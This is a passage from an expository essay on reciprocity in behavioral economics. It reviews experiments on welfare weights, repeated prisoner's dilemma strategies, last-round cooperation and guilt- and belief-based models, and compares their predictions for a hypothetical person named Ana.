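| 5 each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, nothing for the responder | 9% |

A welfare weight that depends only on payoffs predicts the same rejection rate in every row. Responders reject only if their weight is below −0.25, and about a third of them fell below that threshold when the alternative the proposer had passed up changed from a greedier split to an even one. Payoffs also matter, since 18% rejected the offer when the proposer had no alternative.

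These results show that a record of acts should include the options each person had, but not that it must include beliefs about beliefs. A rule like "taking 8 when 5 each was available is misconduct" also fits the results. The evidence on whether beliefs about beliefs are needed is mixed. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, te Velde and Weber, 2014) reviews an experiment by Dhaene and Bouckaert in which most people's choices were consistent with the Dufwenberg–Kirchsteiger model. It also cites a finding that people return a gift even when the giver's only motive was to get something back. A felt obligation can explain that finding, but the giver's good intentions or good character cannot.

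### Reciprocity without any reaction to kindness

A person can also look reciprocal for reasons unrelated to the partner's behavior. Suppose again that Ben moves first and Ana sees what he did. If he helped, helping him back gives each of them 2, while refusing gives her 3 and him −1. If he refused, helping gives her −1 and him 3, while refusing gives both 0. If her weights on the two payoffs add to 1, helping is worthwhile in the first case when her weight on Ben's payoff while ahead exceeds 0.25, and in the second when her weight on it while behind exceeds 0.25. If only her weight while ahead exceeds 0.25, she will copy Ben's move in both cases, even though his move changed neither weight.

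Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma*, compared six utility functions on a game of this kind. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, list the six as self-interest, altruism, inequity aversion, conditional concern for welfare, reciprocity, and *homo moralis*, which describes a person who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The subjects played once, choosing a first move and a reply to each possible first move. They also stated what they expected others to do, so Miettinen and colleagues could use measured beliefs where most studies assume them. The functions differed clearly in how well they fit, and the best explained about 80% of behavior. But one game with one set of payoffs allows only four patterns of reply, and as Ana's case shows,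 the most common form of reciprocity is compatible with more than one of the six functions.

### How large the weights are

To measure the reaction to kindness separately, an experimenter has to hold the payoffs fixed and change only what the partner did. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, did this with 174 students in Zurich, who each made 117 choices in each of two sessions three months apart. In 39 of the choices, a student chose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner who had done nothing. The other 78 repeated these choices in a situation where the partner could have imposed a third division but had let the student choose instead.

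In one of the kind versions, the partner gives up a division worth 550 to the student and 530 to the partner. The student then chooses between 1,050 with 270 for the partner and 690 with 390 for the partner. Either way, the partner's decision leaves the student better off and the partner worse off. In the unkind versions, the student loses either way and the partner stands to gain. Bruhin and colleagues fitted the Charness–Rabin formula with an extra term for kindness and modeled noise with a softmax rule. They dropped 14 students whose choices were too inconsistent for estimation. The table gives the results from the first session, on the scale where weights add to 1.

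| | Share of students | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind | Change after kindness | Change after unkindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | – | 0.26 | 0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| Strongly altruistic | 41% | 0.46 | 0.16 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Averse to being behind | 12% | −0.15* | −0.44 | +0.17* | −0.08* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

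Bruhin and colleagues derived the three types from the data rather than defining them in advance, and no purely selfish type appeared. For the average student, who is ahead matters more than what the partner has done. When ahead, this student would pay about 33 cents to give the partner another dollar, and at most 50 cents if the partner has been kind. These amounts correspond to weights of about 0.25 and 0.33 in the formula, or welfare weights of 0.33 and 0.50. The 50 cents may be too high, because the effect of kindness fell from 0.072 to 0.029 in the second session, which lowers the figure to 38 cents. None of the other average weights changed significantly.

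Students differed widely from the average. A strongly altruistic student who is ahead would pay 86 cents to give the partner a dollar, and $1.59 if the partner had been kind. A moderately altruistic one would pay 15 cents whether or not the partner had been kind. The students who hate being behind would pay to reduce the partner's payoff. Bruhin and colleagues put the amount at 78 cents per dollar, but their utility formula gives about 30 cents. About three quarters of the students fell into the same type in both sessions, though only 9 of the 19 in this last group did.

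The types also predicted behavior in other games. In ten games where students decided whether to repay a partner's trust, personality, intelligence and background explained 6% of the variance. Adding each student's type raised this to 35%. Separate weights for each student did no better, probably because estimates for individuals are noisy. Types may therefore be enough when there is little data on each person.

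Reactions to conduct may well be larger outside this design. When Bruhin and colleagues asked students to rate the partner's acts from 1 (very unkind) to 5 (very kind), the kind acts averaged between 3.8 and 4.8, but the unkind ones averaged only between 2.1 and 2.8, so on average students rated none of them as very unkind. In a follow-up game, the partner could take 900 and leave the student 300 instead of choosing 600 each, and the student could then pay 10 to take 100 from the partner. Paying makes sense only for someone whose weight on the partner's payoff is below −0.11. The estimated weight in that position was about 0.04 for a moderately altruistic student and about 0.11 for a strongly altruistic one, so neither type should have punished, but both did. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that blatant unfairness triggers a much stronger reaction, and recommend measuring how kind or hostile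 an act seems to the person it affects.

### Pressure that looks like regard

In all of these models, people who give want to give. Malmendier and colleagues tested that assumption in an experiment at Berkeley in which one person divided $10 with another. In some groups, the other person had just been given $2 to divide and had either shared $1 or kept it all, without knowing that the $10 was coming. In half the conditions, the person with the $10 could also opt out, keeping it all without the other ever learning that there had been anything to share.

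| What the other person had done | Average gift, no way out | Average gift, with a way out | Took the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.00 | $1.21 | 50% |
| Shared $1 | $2.39 | $1.71 | 32% |
| Kept the $2 | $0.70 | $0.31 | 59% |

Gifts fell in every row when people had a way out, which would not happen if they gave only out of regard for the other person. Some of the giving therefore came from reluctance to be seen refusing. Malmendier and colleagues then fitted a model with separate terms for wanting to share and for social pressure. It implies that 31% of people would share with a stranger if nobody could find out, rising to 52% after a kindness and falling to 16% after a selfish act. Without the social pressure term, the model implies that about half of people would share with a stranger of their own accord.

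The mistake mostly affects the estimated level. The increase in willingness to share after a kindness was nearly the same with and without the pressure term (1.89 and 1.68 in the model's units), because the pressure hardly changed. After a selfish act the pressure seems to weaken, so a model that holds it constant overstates the fall in regard. Wealth also complicates the comparison, since a person who kept the $2 needed a gift less. When that $2 is counted as part of what the other person ended up with, the drop in the bottom row is no longer statistically significant.

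The Zurich students could not opt out either, so their baseline of 33 cents may partly reflect pressure. The rise after a kindness is probably closer to a real change in regard.

### What a fixed weight gets wrong

These estimates allow a rough calculation of the error from assuming a fixed weight. Suppose the average Zurich student faces Ana's choice of whether to pay 1 so that a partner gains 3, with the noise *σ* at 0.455 as before. If one weight is fitted to equal numbers of choices from two situations that call for different weights, the predicted rate of helping falls midway between the two true rates, so it is wrong by half the gap in each situation.

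| What the single weight ignores | Chance of helping, first session | Error | Chance of helping, second session | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the partner was kind or unkind (student ahead) | 75% or 41% | 17 points | 57% or 37% | 10 points |
| Whether the student is ahead or behind | 53% or 17% | 18 points | 49% or 19% | 15 points |
| Whether the student is strongly or moderately altruistic (student ahead) | 97% or 23% | 37 points | 99% or 18% | 40 points |

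The exact figures depend on the noise, but they suggest that someone inferring weights from behavior gains most by letting the weights differ between people, as Villin and Dimitrakakis do. The next largest gain comes from letting each person's weight depend on who is ahead, which requires no memory of what the partner did. Adding the partner's conduct helps about as much as this in the first session's figures, and less in the second's. But once the two altruistic types have separate weights, conduct adds little at Ana's prices. In the first session's figures, a strong altruist who is ahead helps nearly always after a kindness and 92% of the time after an unkindness. For a moderate altruist who is ahead, the rates are 23% and 19%. Predictions that ignore conduct are therefore off by 4 points or less. The error would be larger for strong altruists if helping were more expensive, because their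 weights change the most.

None of the Zurich types resembles Ana. On the scale where weights add to 1, her choices imply a weight of about 0.41 on Ben and −0.03 on Carl. This 0.44 gap is about four times the average student's gap between kind and unkind partners, and twice the gap for a strong altruist. But the students were reacting to a single act by a stranger, and Ana has dealt with both men many times. Either a long record changes people's weights much more than one favor or slight does, or much of the difference in how she treats Ben and Carl comes from something other than her weights.

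## What people do in repeated games, and why

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, which economists have run in laboratories many times, is closer to Ana's situation than the Zurich experiment is. In the usual design, two students sit at computers and choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. After each round, the game continues with a known probability. When it ends, each student gets a new partner and starts again. Researchers can see in detail from the records how people respond to a partner's past choices, but they have had to change the game to learn why.

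### Responses to the last round

Most descriptions of play use strategies that look back only one round. Such a strategy consists of five numbers: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one such strategy. Another, grim trigger, cooperates until either player defects, then defects for good. A semi-grim player nearly always cooperates after mutual cooperation, rarely after mutual defection, and sometimes when only one of the two cooperated.

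| | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semi-grim | Varies | About 0.9 | About 0.3 | About 0.3 | About 0.1 |
| Experienced players | Varies | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The bottom row comes from Backhaus and Breitmoser's *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022; published in the *European Economic Review* in 2026). They reanalyzed 12 experiments with more than 1,900 people and almost 145,000 decisions. The averages are for the second half of each session, but first-half averages differ by at most about five percentage points.

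Backhaus and Breitmoser's statistical model sorts the players into three types. Defectors defect with high probability in every round. Strong cooperators and cautious cooperators both play semi-grim but open differently. In the simplest version of the model, a strong cooperator cooperates in the first round 9 times in 10 and a cautious one 3 times in 10. The usual interpretation is that players expect cooperation after mutual cooperation and defection after mutual defection, and are unsure what to expect after anything else. Choices that look random to an observer can still feel deliberate to the player, and Backhaus and Breitmoser don't assume that players consciously randomize.

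Ana helps Ben 9 times in 10 and Carl 1 time in 10, which are also the semi-grim rates after mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If most of her rounds with Ben follow a round in which both helped, and most of her rounds with Carl follow one in which both refused, semi-grim fits her record as well as tit-for-tat does. The two strategies differ after the rarer rounds in which only one player helps. If Carl helps when Ana refuses, she helps him next time under tit-for-tat but probably doesn't under semi-grim. Two semi-grim players also find it hard to recover from a one-sided round. Each defects next with probability 0.7, so the chance that both defect is 49% and the chance that both cooperate is only 9%.

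### Cooperation without reciprocity

Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, found that after a round in which one player cooperated and the other defected, the two cooperate about equally often in the next round. Their rates differed clearly in only one of the 18 versions of the game he examined, which came from four experiments. One might expect the player who cooperated to cooperate less, since that player has a grievance and the other has a debt. The larger collection of data gives much the same result. Among experienced players, the gap is 5 points in the expected direction, but it is not significant after Backhaus and Breitmoser correct for running several tests.

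Breitmoser also explains why selfish players might behave this way. Suppose they follow the softmax rule and look back one round. The last round then matters to a player only as a guide to what the partner will do now. If players cooperate more after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection, it must be because they are more inclined to cooperate when they expect cooperation. It follows that if Ana has just helped and Ben has just refused, the two must be equally likely to help next. If Ana were more likely to help, Ben would be facing the more helpful partner, which would make him more likely to help than Ana, a contradiction. The same argument rules out Ben being more likely to help.

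"No reciprocity" here means only that the data don't show a difference between the wronged player and the wrongdoer. A conditional-weight model in which the weight follows the partner's last act predicts such a difference, because the wronged player's weight should fall and the wrongdoer's should rise. The data do clearly show direct reciprocity. Among experienced players who have just cooperated, 97% cooperate again if the partner also cooperated and 33% if the partner defected.

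This evidence against conditional weights is weaker than it looks, because people who have just cooperated tend to be more cooperative in general. That raises the average cooperation rate among players who cooperated and were wronged, and lowers it among those who wronged a cooperating partner, which could hide a real reaction to the partner's act. Backhaus and Breitmoser recognize this problem and model different types of player separately, and both cooperating types still show the semi-grim pattern. However, three types cannot capture every difference between people, and a weight that builds up over many rounds would respond little to the last one.

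### Why estimates of strategies disagree

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, who reviewed the same 12 experiments in 2018, describe the players differently. They introduced a method that assumes each person follows one pure strategy from a list, apart from occasional slips, and estimates how many people follow each. A pure strategy prescribes a definite move in every situation. By this method, always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger account for about 70% of players in most versions of the game.

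The estimates depend heavily on which strategies are on the list. From the same data on one version of the game, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55% of players used tit-for-tat, while Breitmoser estimated that 90% used semi-grim. In an extreme example from Backhaus and Breitmoser, the list contains only tit-for-tat and always defecting, so the method classifies everyone as one or the other, even if nobody plays either.

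To give pure strategies the best chance, they fitted 1,046 combinations of them, let players switch strategies between games, and chose the best combination for each version of the game. Their three types still fitted better. A simpler check also counts against pure strategies. After a round in which only the partner defected, a player following any standard pure strategy except always cooperating would defect. Yet among experienced players with at least five such rounds, only 141 of 448 cooperated after them at a rate significantly different from one half. This check is weaker evidence than the comparison of fits, because with as few as five rounds, a single mistake can hide a pure strategy.

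People move toward tit-for-tat when they have to state a rule in advance. Backhaus and Breitmoser describe an experiment by Romero and Rosokha in which participants first played normally and later had to commit to a rule for 20 games. Participants' chance of cooperating after a round in which only they had cooperated fell from 35% to 17%, while their chance of cooperating after a round in which only they had defected stayed at about 45%. If someone asks Ana for her policy, she may therefore describe a more reciprocal one than she follows.

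The estimates also bear on whether players calculate future returns. As the continuation probability rises, more people play as cooperators and fewer as defectors. But the cooperators' responses to each outcome hardly change, and Backhaus and Breitmoser could not explain those responses as the best reply to what other players actually do. In a review of the field, Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) similarly conclude that theory describes well when people cooperate but has trouble predicting their strategies in games with no fixed end. This pattern fits poorly with a model in which Ana works out the future return on each favor. It also fits poorly with one in which only her feelings about Ben and Carl matter, because the expected length of the game affects whether people play as cooperators or defectors.

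### When there is no next round

Ana stops helping Ben at their last meeting if her help was strategic, but continues if she cares about him. In an ordinary experiment, though, last-round defection is ambiguous, because some players defect when they have nothing more to gain and others defect because they expect their partner to. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012) presents a game that separates the two reasons.

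One player moves first and the other replies. In every round, the second mover chooses how to reply to cooperation and to defection if the game continues, and how to reply to each if this round is the last. The players learn which case applies only after these choices are made. Second movers therefore don't have to guess what the first mover will do, and each reveals how they would act with and without future rounds.

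Mutual cooperation pays 22 points each and mutual defection 15. A player who defects alone gets 33, and the other gets 10. A selfish player who defects on a cooperator gains 11 points now and, if cooperation then ends for good, loses 7 in each later round. The threat is strong enough only if the continuation probability is at least

$$\frac{33-22}{33-15} = \frac{11}{18} \approx 0.61$$

Reuben and Suetens set the probability of another round at 0.60, so the expected number of further rounds is 1.5. At 7 points a round, those are worth 10.5 points, slightly less than the 11 points from defecting. So if everyone were selfish and knew it, nobody should cooperate. A selfish player may still cooperate to keep a partner who might be a sincere reciprocator, and Reuben and Suetens calculate that this is worthwhile even if only 2.8% of first movers are sincere reciprocators.

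| Second mover's strategy | If the game continues | If this is the last round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Build a reputation | Copy the first mover | Defect | 33% |
| Reciprocate throughout | Copy the first mover | Copy the first mover | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
| Anything else | | | 13% |

Among second movers who copied the first mover while the game could continue, only about one in seven also did so in the last round. If Ana were one of these second movers, an observer who had seen only her earlier rounds should expect about a 6 in 7 chance that she would stop helping Ben in the last round.

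The odds are based on very few people. The experiment had 180 participants, but only 30 were second movers in the version that yields these shares, so the 6% who reciprocated steadily were fewer than two people. Another 6% chose to defect while the game could continue and to copy the first mover in the last round. That strategy is hard to explain by any motive, so confusion alone might produce a share as large as that of the steady reciprocators.

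The 6% also leaves out some people who would not exploit a cooperator in the last round. The share of people who answered cooperation with cooperation, whatever else they did, was 48% while the game could continue and 21% in the last round. Having no future rounds therefore removed more than half of this cooperation, but a good deal remained.

Reuben and Suetens also explained the 33-point fall in overall cooperation in the last round. They attribute 19 points to first movers who expected to be exploited and 14 to second movers who had been cooperating for strategic reasons. An observer who attributed the whole fall to selfishness would misread those first movers, who may simply have judged their partners accurately.

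People who cooperate only while a game continues are not necessarily calculating what benefits them. In a later experiment, reported in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens (2018) chose payoffs that made this kind of reciprocity a mistake for a selfish player, whatever the player believed about others. It was still one of the most common cooperative strategies. The cost of the mistake affected how often people made it, but could not explain why so many did. Some people may follow a rule of thumb, learned outside the laboratory, to treat a partner well while the relationship lasts.

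### Two more cases for self-interest

Cabral and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a game of exchanging favors. In each round, the two players were randomly assigned payoffs, which they received only if both agreed. The sum of the payoffs was never negative, but one player's payoff could be, so accepting a loss was a favor to the other player. They measured each player's past kindness with an index. Accepting a loss of 60 counted as 0.6 units of kindness, and refusing it counted as 0.4 units of unkindness, because refusing a larger sacrifice is less unkind.

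A selfish player who expects favors in return should accept any loss up to some limit, regardless of how much the partner stands to gain. For 74% of the 132 students, only their own payoff had a detectable effect on their decisions, which fits this description. Another 19% also responded to the partner's gain. Only 3.7%, about five people, responded to the partner's past kindness. But the test could have missed small reactions to kindness, because it had to detect them person by person from about a hundred decisions each, many of which were easy because both players gained. In the summary of the version published in 2014, Cabral and colleagues keep the main conclusion but add that they found "a more subtle way in which past kindness affects behavior."

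*Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) tests whether generous people cooperate more. Students in the Boston area played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each intended move had a 1 in 8 chance of being reversed. They then divided $6 with a stranger who would take part later, and 45% gave something. When the benefit of cooperation was only 1.5 times its cost, too little for selfish players to sustain cooperation, those who gave money cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than those who gave nothing. When the benefit was at least twice the cost, giving did not predict cooperation.

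Most of the students also said they cooperated to earn the most points in the long run. Between 69% and 88%, depending on the situation and the comparison, rated this motive above helping the other player, doing the right thing or avoiding upsetting them. However, self-reports may be inaccurate, and a wish not to upset the other player also predicted how much people cooperated overall.

Dreber and colleagues found that a fixed welfare weight of 0.22 on the partner's payoff explained play fairly well when the benefit of cooperation was 1.5 times the cost, but poorly when it was four times the cost. At the higher ratio, the best strategies under that weight would have been to cooperate always or to forgive two defections in a row, and few people did either. About 23% always defected, although this earned about 21 points a game, compared with nearly 30 for the most profitable strategies. Dreber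 and colleagues suspect that these players had mistaken beliefs. People who never cooperate don't see how partners respond to cooperation, so they can go on thinking that it wouldn't be profitable. An IRL program that assumed correct beliefs would have to attribute their lower earnings to spite or noise.

Dividing money with a stranger is a poor test of conditional weights. The stranger has not yet treated the giver well or badly, so the gift measures only the weight a person starts with. Someone who gives strangers nothing may still care about a partner who has cooperated for ten rounds. Dreber and colleagues say they cannot reject preferences based on reciprocity or intentions, though they think such theories are often too flexible to predict much in repeated games.

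### Sorting people by how they treat a cooperator

*Social preferences under the shadow of the future* (Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi, 2025) used a measure closer to reciprocity. First, 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn played a single prisoner's dilemma, each choosing a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. The 44% who answered cooperation with cooperation counted as prosocial, and the rest as selfish. The students then played 20 repeated games in groups that were all prosocial, all selfish or mixed, changing partners within the group after each game.

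For these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 0.67. The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Continuation probability | Students knew their group's type | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | 72% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.6 | No | 68% | 46% | 22% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 85% | 67% | 40% |

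The differences appeared at the start and lasted. Prosocial groups cooperated far more even at 0.8, where self-interest alone could have sustained cooperation in every group. Telling students their group's type made little difference, so that information doesn't explain the gap.

Kölle and colleagues argue that group composition explains why earlier studies found so little connection between social preferences and cooperation. Most people who return cooperation won't cooperate with a defector. In a mixed group they meet defectors and start to defect, so their behavior comes to resemble everyone else's. When the students knew their group's type and the continuation probability was 0.6, cooperation in mixed groups started at an intermediate level and fell toward the level in selfish groups. An observer who saw a prosocial person only in mixed groups would underestimate how much that person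 cares about a cooperative partner.

However, separating the types did not reliably raise overall cooperation. In the first row of the table, the prosocial and selfish groups together average 45%, compared with 35% for the mixed groups. The corresponding averages are 45% and 46% in the second row, and about 63% and 67% in the third. The large gaps between groups therefore mostly reflect differences between the people in them, and playing with similar people sustains those differences.

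These differences probably have more to do with values or norms than with skill. Prosocial and selfish students did about equally well on an intelligence test. In another task, students could put each of 50 balls in either of two urns, and the rule was to use the urn that paid half as much. The prosocial students put an average of 23 balls there, and the selfish students 15. People may therefore return cooperation partly out of a habit of following rules, including a rule that one should return favors, and they could do so without changing how they regard their partner.

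### Reciprocity in a single round

Conditional cooperation is common even in one-shot games, where players have no future rounds to consider. Most of this evidence comes from public goods games, in which group members decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

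*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, with more than 7,000 observations in total. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and giving a fixed positive amount regardless of what others gave was very rare. The sample is far larger than those of the last-round experiments. But participants in this task respond to a hypothetical average contribution from their group, and no partner has built up a record, so we can learn little from it about how regard changes over a relationship.

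The single game that Kölle and colleagues used is a sharper test of whether welfare weights are fixed. Cooperating costs a player 10 euros and gives the partner 15, whether the partner cooperates or defects. A person with a fixed welfare weight should therefore make the same choice in both cases, apart from noise. Yet 40% cooperated only with a cooperator, while 4% cooperated in both cases and 53% in neither. The conditional cooperators must either have a weight that depends on the partner's act or on who is ahead, or follow a norm with the same effect.

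### The price of returning a favor

In Germany, 44% returned cooperation in the single game, while only 21% did so in the last round in Tilburg. The difference in cost may explain part of this gap. In Germany, a selfless reply cost 10 and gave the partner 15, so it was worth making for anyone with a welfare weight above 0.67. In Tilburg, it cost 11 and gave the partner 12, which requires a weight above 0.92. The strongly altruistic students in Zurich would have paid 86 cents to give a dollar to a partner who had done nothing, so they would have paid the Tilburg price only if the partner had first been kind to them. The Tilburg result therefore underestimates how many people would return a favor when doing so is cheap, as in Ana's game, where the required weight is just 0.33.

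The amount second movers had to give up to help first movers cannot explain all of the Tilburg results. A second mover who cooperated with a defector gave up only 5 points and gave the defector 18, which requires a weight of at least 0.28 on the other person's points. Someone with a fixed weight between 0.28 and 0.92 should therefore have cooperated with defectors and defected on cooperators. In the last round, 1% of second movers did this, while 16% did the reverse. So even the experiment that most strongly supports strategic motives includes some last-round behavior that neither self-interest nor a fixed weight can explain.

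The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Experiments by Reuben and Suetens and by Cabral and colleagues indicate that much cooperation depends on expecting to interact again. Those by Kölle and colleagues indicate that people differ in how they treat a cooperator when they won't interact again, and that these differences carry over into repeated play. The same person can cooperate both to gain from future rounds and to reciprocate. The Tilburg shares are too imprecise to show how often each motive dominates. The differences between the German groups are better established, but they don't show how much each motive contributes to any one person's cooperation.

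Almost all the participants were students dealing anonymously with other students for small sums. *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications, lists a study in Russia that found a similar share of conditional cooperators to the original Swiss study but a different mix of other types. In *The effect of sequentiality on cooperation in repeated games*, Ghidoni and Suetens (2020) found that behavior also changes a good deal when players move in turn, because the second mover no longer has to guess what the first will do. Applying the shares from Tilburg to the 12 experiments in which players moved at the same time is therefore risky.

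The relationships were also short. Games lasted 2.7 rounds on average in Tilburg, and 2.4 or 4.9 in Germany, depending on the continuation probability. The pairs in Tilburg played only one such game. Cabral and colleagues kept some pairs together for ten games in a row, or about a hundred rounds. Those players accepted losses of up to about 19 units for each other, compared with 10 to 13 among players who changed partners after every game. Playing together for longer may have made them care more about each other, as it might have with Ana and Ben, but they could also expect more future favors.

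## Why the same behavior fits a value, a strategy or a belief

People in repeated games both look ahead and react to what their partners have done, and it is rarely possible to tell from a record of play how much each contributes. The same is true of Ana's record. With the noise *σ* at 0.455 again, a model fits her choices with Ben after rounds in which both helped if helping him is worth 1 more to her than refusing. It fits her choices with Carl after rounds in which he refused if helping him is worth 1 less than refusing.

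### Three models of Ana

The simplest conditional-weight model gives Ana the weights from the values account, two thirds on a partner who helped her last time and zero on one who refused. She considers only the current round.

Now suppose that Ana cares only about her own payoffs but looks ahead. She and Ben both play grim trigger, so one refusal ends the cooperation for good. If both keep helping, she gets 2 in every round. If she refuses, she gets 3 now and nothing afterward. With a continuation probability of *δ*, helping pays when

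$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{3}$$

Under grim trigger, Ben would have stopped helping Ana for good after her first lapse, so tit-for-tat describes him better. If he copies her last move, she loses 1 now by helping him and gains 3 in the next round, which happens with probability *δ*. Helping is then worth 3*δ* − 1 more than refusing, so it is again the better choice when *δ* is above one third. When *δ* is two thirds, the difference is 1. Ben responded less reliably in the opening example, so *δ* had to be five sixths for the same difference. Ana still only loses 1 by helping Carl.

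In the third model, proposed by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, Ana's weight on a partner is her belief that he is a reciprocator like her. That belief starts at 0.5, with the rest of the probability split evenly between a selfish type and an altruist who values everyone equally. Reciprocators and altruists help on a first meeting and selfish players refuse, but any of them may make a mistake. Most of the simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use an error rate of 2.5%. At that rate, Bayes' rule raises Ana's belief in Ben to 0.66 after he helps once and lowers her belief in Carl to 0.02 after he refuses once. More help from Ben barely raises her belief, because an altruist would have helped too. These beliefs almost equal the first model's weights of two thirds and zero.

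### Selfish programs that learned tit-for-tat

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that simple learning programs can arrive at something like the selfish model on their own. They trained pairs of programs on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program kept a table estimating its long-run earnings from cooperating and from defecting after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. After every round, it moved one estimate toward the payoff it had just received plus the discounted value of its best next choice. The other program's payoff did not enter the calculation.

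The share of trained programs that played tit-for-tat ranged from 0% to 18.5% across the 12 versions of the game. It was highest when the discount factor, which plays the same role as the continuation probability, was 0.95. Each program's reward was only its own payoff, but an observer who saw one return cooperation and punish defection might infer that it valued partners who treated it well.

The experiment shows that selfish rewards can produce reciprocity, but it is weak evidence about why people reciprocate. In one version, the discount factor was 0.75, above the 0.4 at which grim trigger could sustain cooperation, yet the programs cooperated in fewer than 1% of rounds, compared with about 60% for people. Many programs also learned to cooperate only after both players had defected, which people don't do. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched the programs within groups of ten, as experimenters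 do with people, tit-for-tat became rare and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger.

### Are the values in the belief model fixed?

The selfish model's reward function is fixed. The belief model is harder to classify because its formula is fixed but its welfare weight is a belief that changes with the partner's conduct. By the definition used here, it is a conditional-weight model in which conduct matters only as evidence. One could also call Ana's values fixed, because she has always wanted to benefit people like herself and is only learning who they are. Both descriptions predict the same choices.

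The agents that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe also choose what they value most in the current round, without planning ahead. Yet in simulated evolution they became the most common type once each pair played at least three rounds together. Reciprocity can thus benefit agents that never calculate its future benefits, so an observer who finds that Ana benefits from helping Ben can't conclude from this that the benefit is her reason for helping.

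Beliefs can also do the work while the values stay fixed in the stricter sense. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, use a utility function in which people feel guilty about having more than their partner:

$$U = x_{\text{own}} - \alpha \max(x_{\text{own}} - x_{\text{partner}},\, 0)$$

The guilt parameter *α* stays the same throughout the game, and only the players' beliefs about each other change. In Ana's game, refusing a partner who helps leaves her 4 ahead, and guilt takes 4*α* off the value of that outcome to her. If she thinks the partner will help with probability *b*, helping is worth 4*αb* − 1 more to her than refusing. With *α* at 0.5, helping is worth 1 more than refusing when she is certain that Ben will help, and 1 less when she is certain that Carl won't. Her weight on a partner's payoff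 changes with who is ahead, as it did for the students in Zurich, but it doesn't depend on how he has treated her.

### Guilt and planning in a trust game

Hula and colleagues developed their model for a ten-round game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and chooses how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. Many trustees return enough for an even split in the last round, when they have nothing more to gain. A selfish reward can't explain this, but guilt can. When a trustee is ahead, returning one unit costs them 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so sharing is worthwhile if the guilt weight *α* is above 0.5.

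The model also describes how far ahead people plan and how deeply they reason about each other. Some of its simulated trustees imitate guilt. A trustee with an *α* of 0.4 has no reason to share in a single round, but one who plans far enough ahead returns more than an even split early on and keeps more later. The simplest kind of investor mistakes this trustee for a guilty one until near the end. An observer who saw only the first half of the rounds would make the same mistake.

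Hula and colleagues fitted the model to 195 pairs of players, including some in which the trustee had borderline personality disorder. On average, the model gave each person's actual choice a probability of about 31%, which is clearly better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options but leaves much of the behavior unexplained.

In tests on simulated players, the method recovered guilt reliably but had more trouble with planning. When the trustee was impulsive, it often misclassified an investor who planned seven rounds ahead as one who planned two, because planning further brings no advantage with such a partner. Estimates of how strategic a person is can therefore depend on whom the person plays with. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* uses estimates from a model of this type to attribute a difference between groups to how far ahead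 people planned.

### Where the predictions differ

The table gives the chance that Ana helps under each model. The selfish model uses a continuation probability of two thirds, and the guilt model, in which Ana considers only the current round, uses an *α* of 0.5.

| Situation | Weight follows conduct | Selfish, looks ahead | Belief sets the weight | Fixed guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, ordinary round | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
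| Carl, ordinary round | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Ben, announced last meeting | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 if she expects him to help, 1 in 10 if not |
| Ben, when nobody can find out what she did | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
| Ben, after a refusal she knows was an accident | 1 in 10 if the weight follows acts, 9 in 10 if it follows intentions | 9 in 10 if he still copies her, 1 in 10 under grim trigger | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
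| New partner, even odds of being cooperative | Depends on her starting weight | 1 in 2 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| New partner, known to return help | Depends on her starting weight | 9 in 10 | 99 in 100 | 9 in 10 |
| Ben, once she knows he helps everyone regardless | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 |

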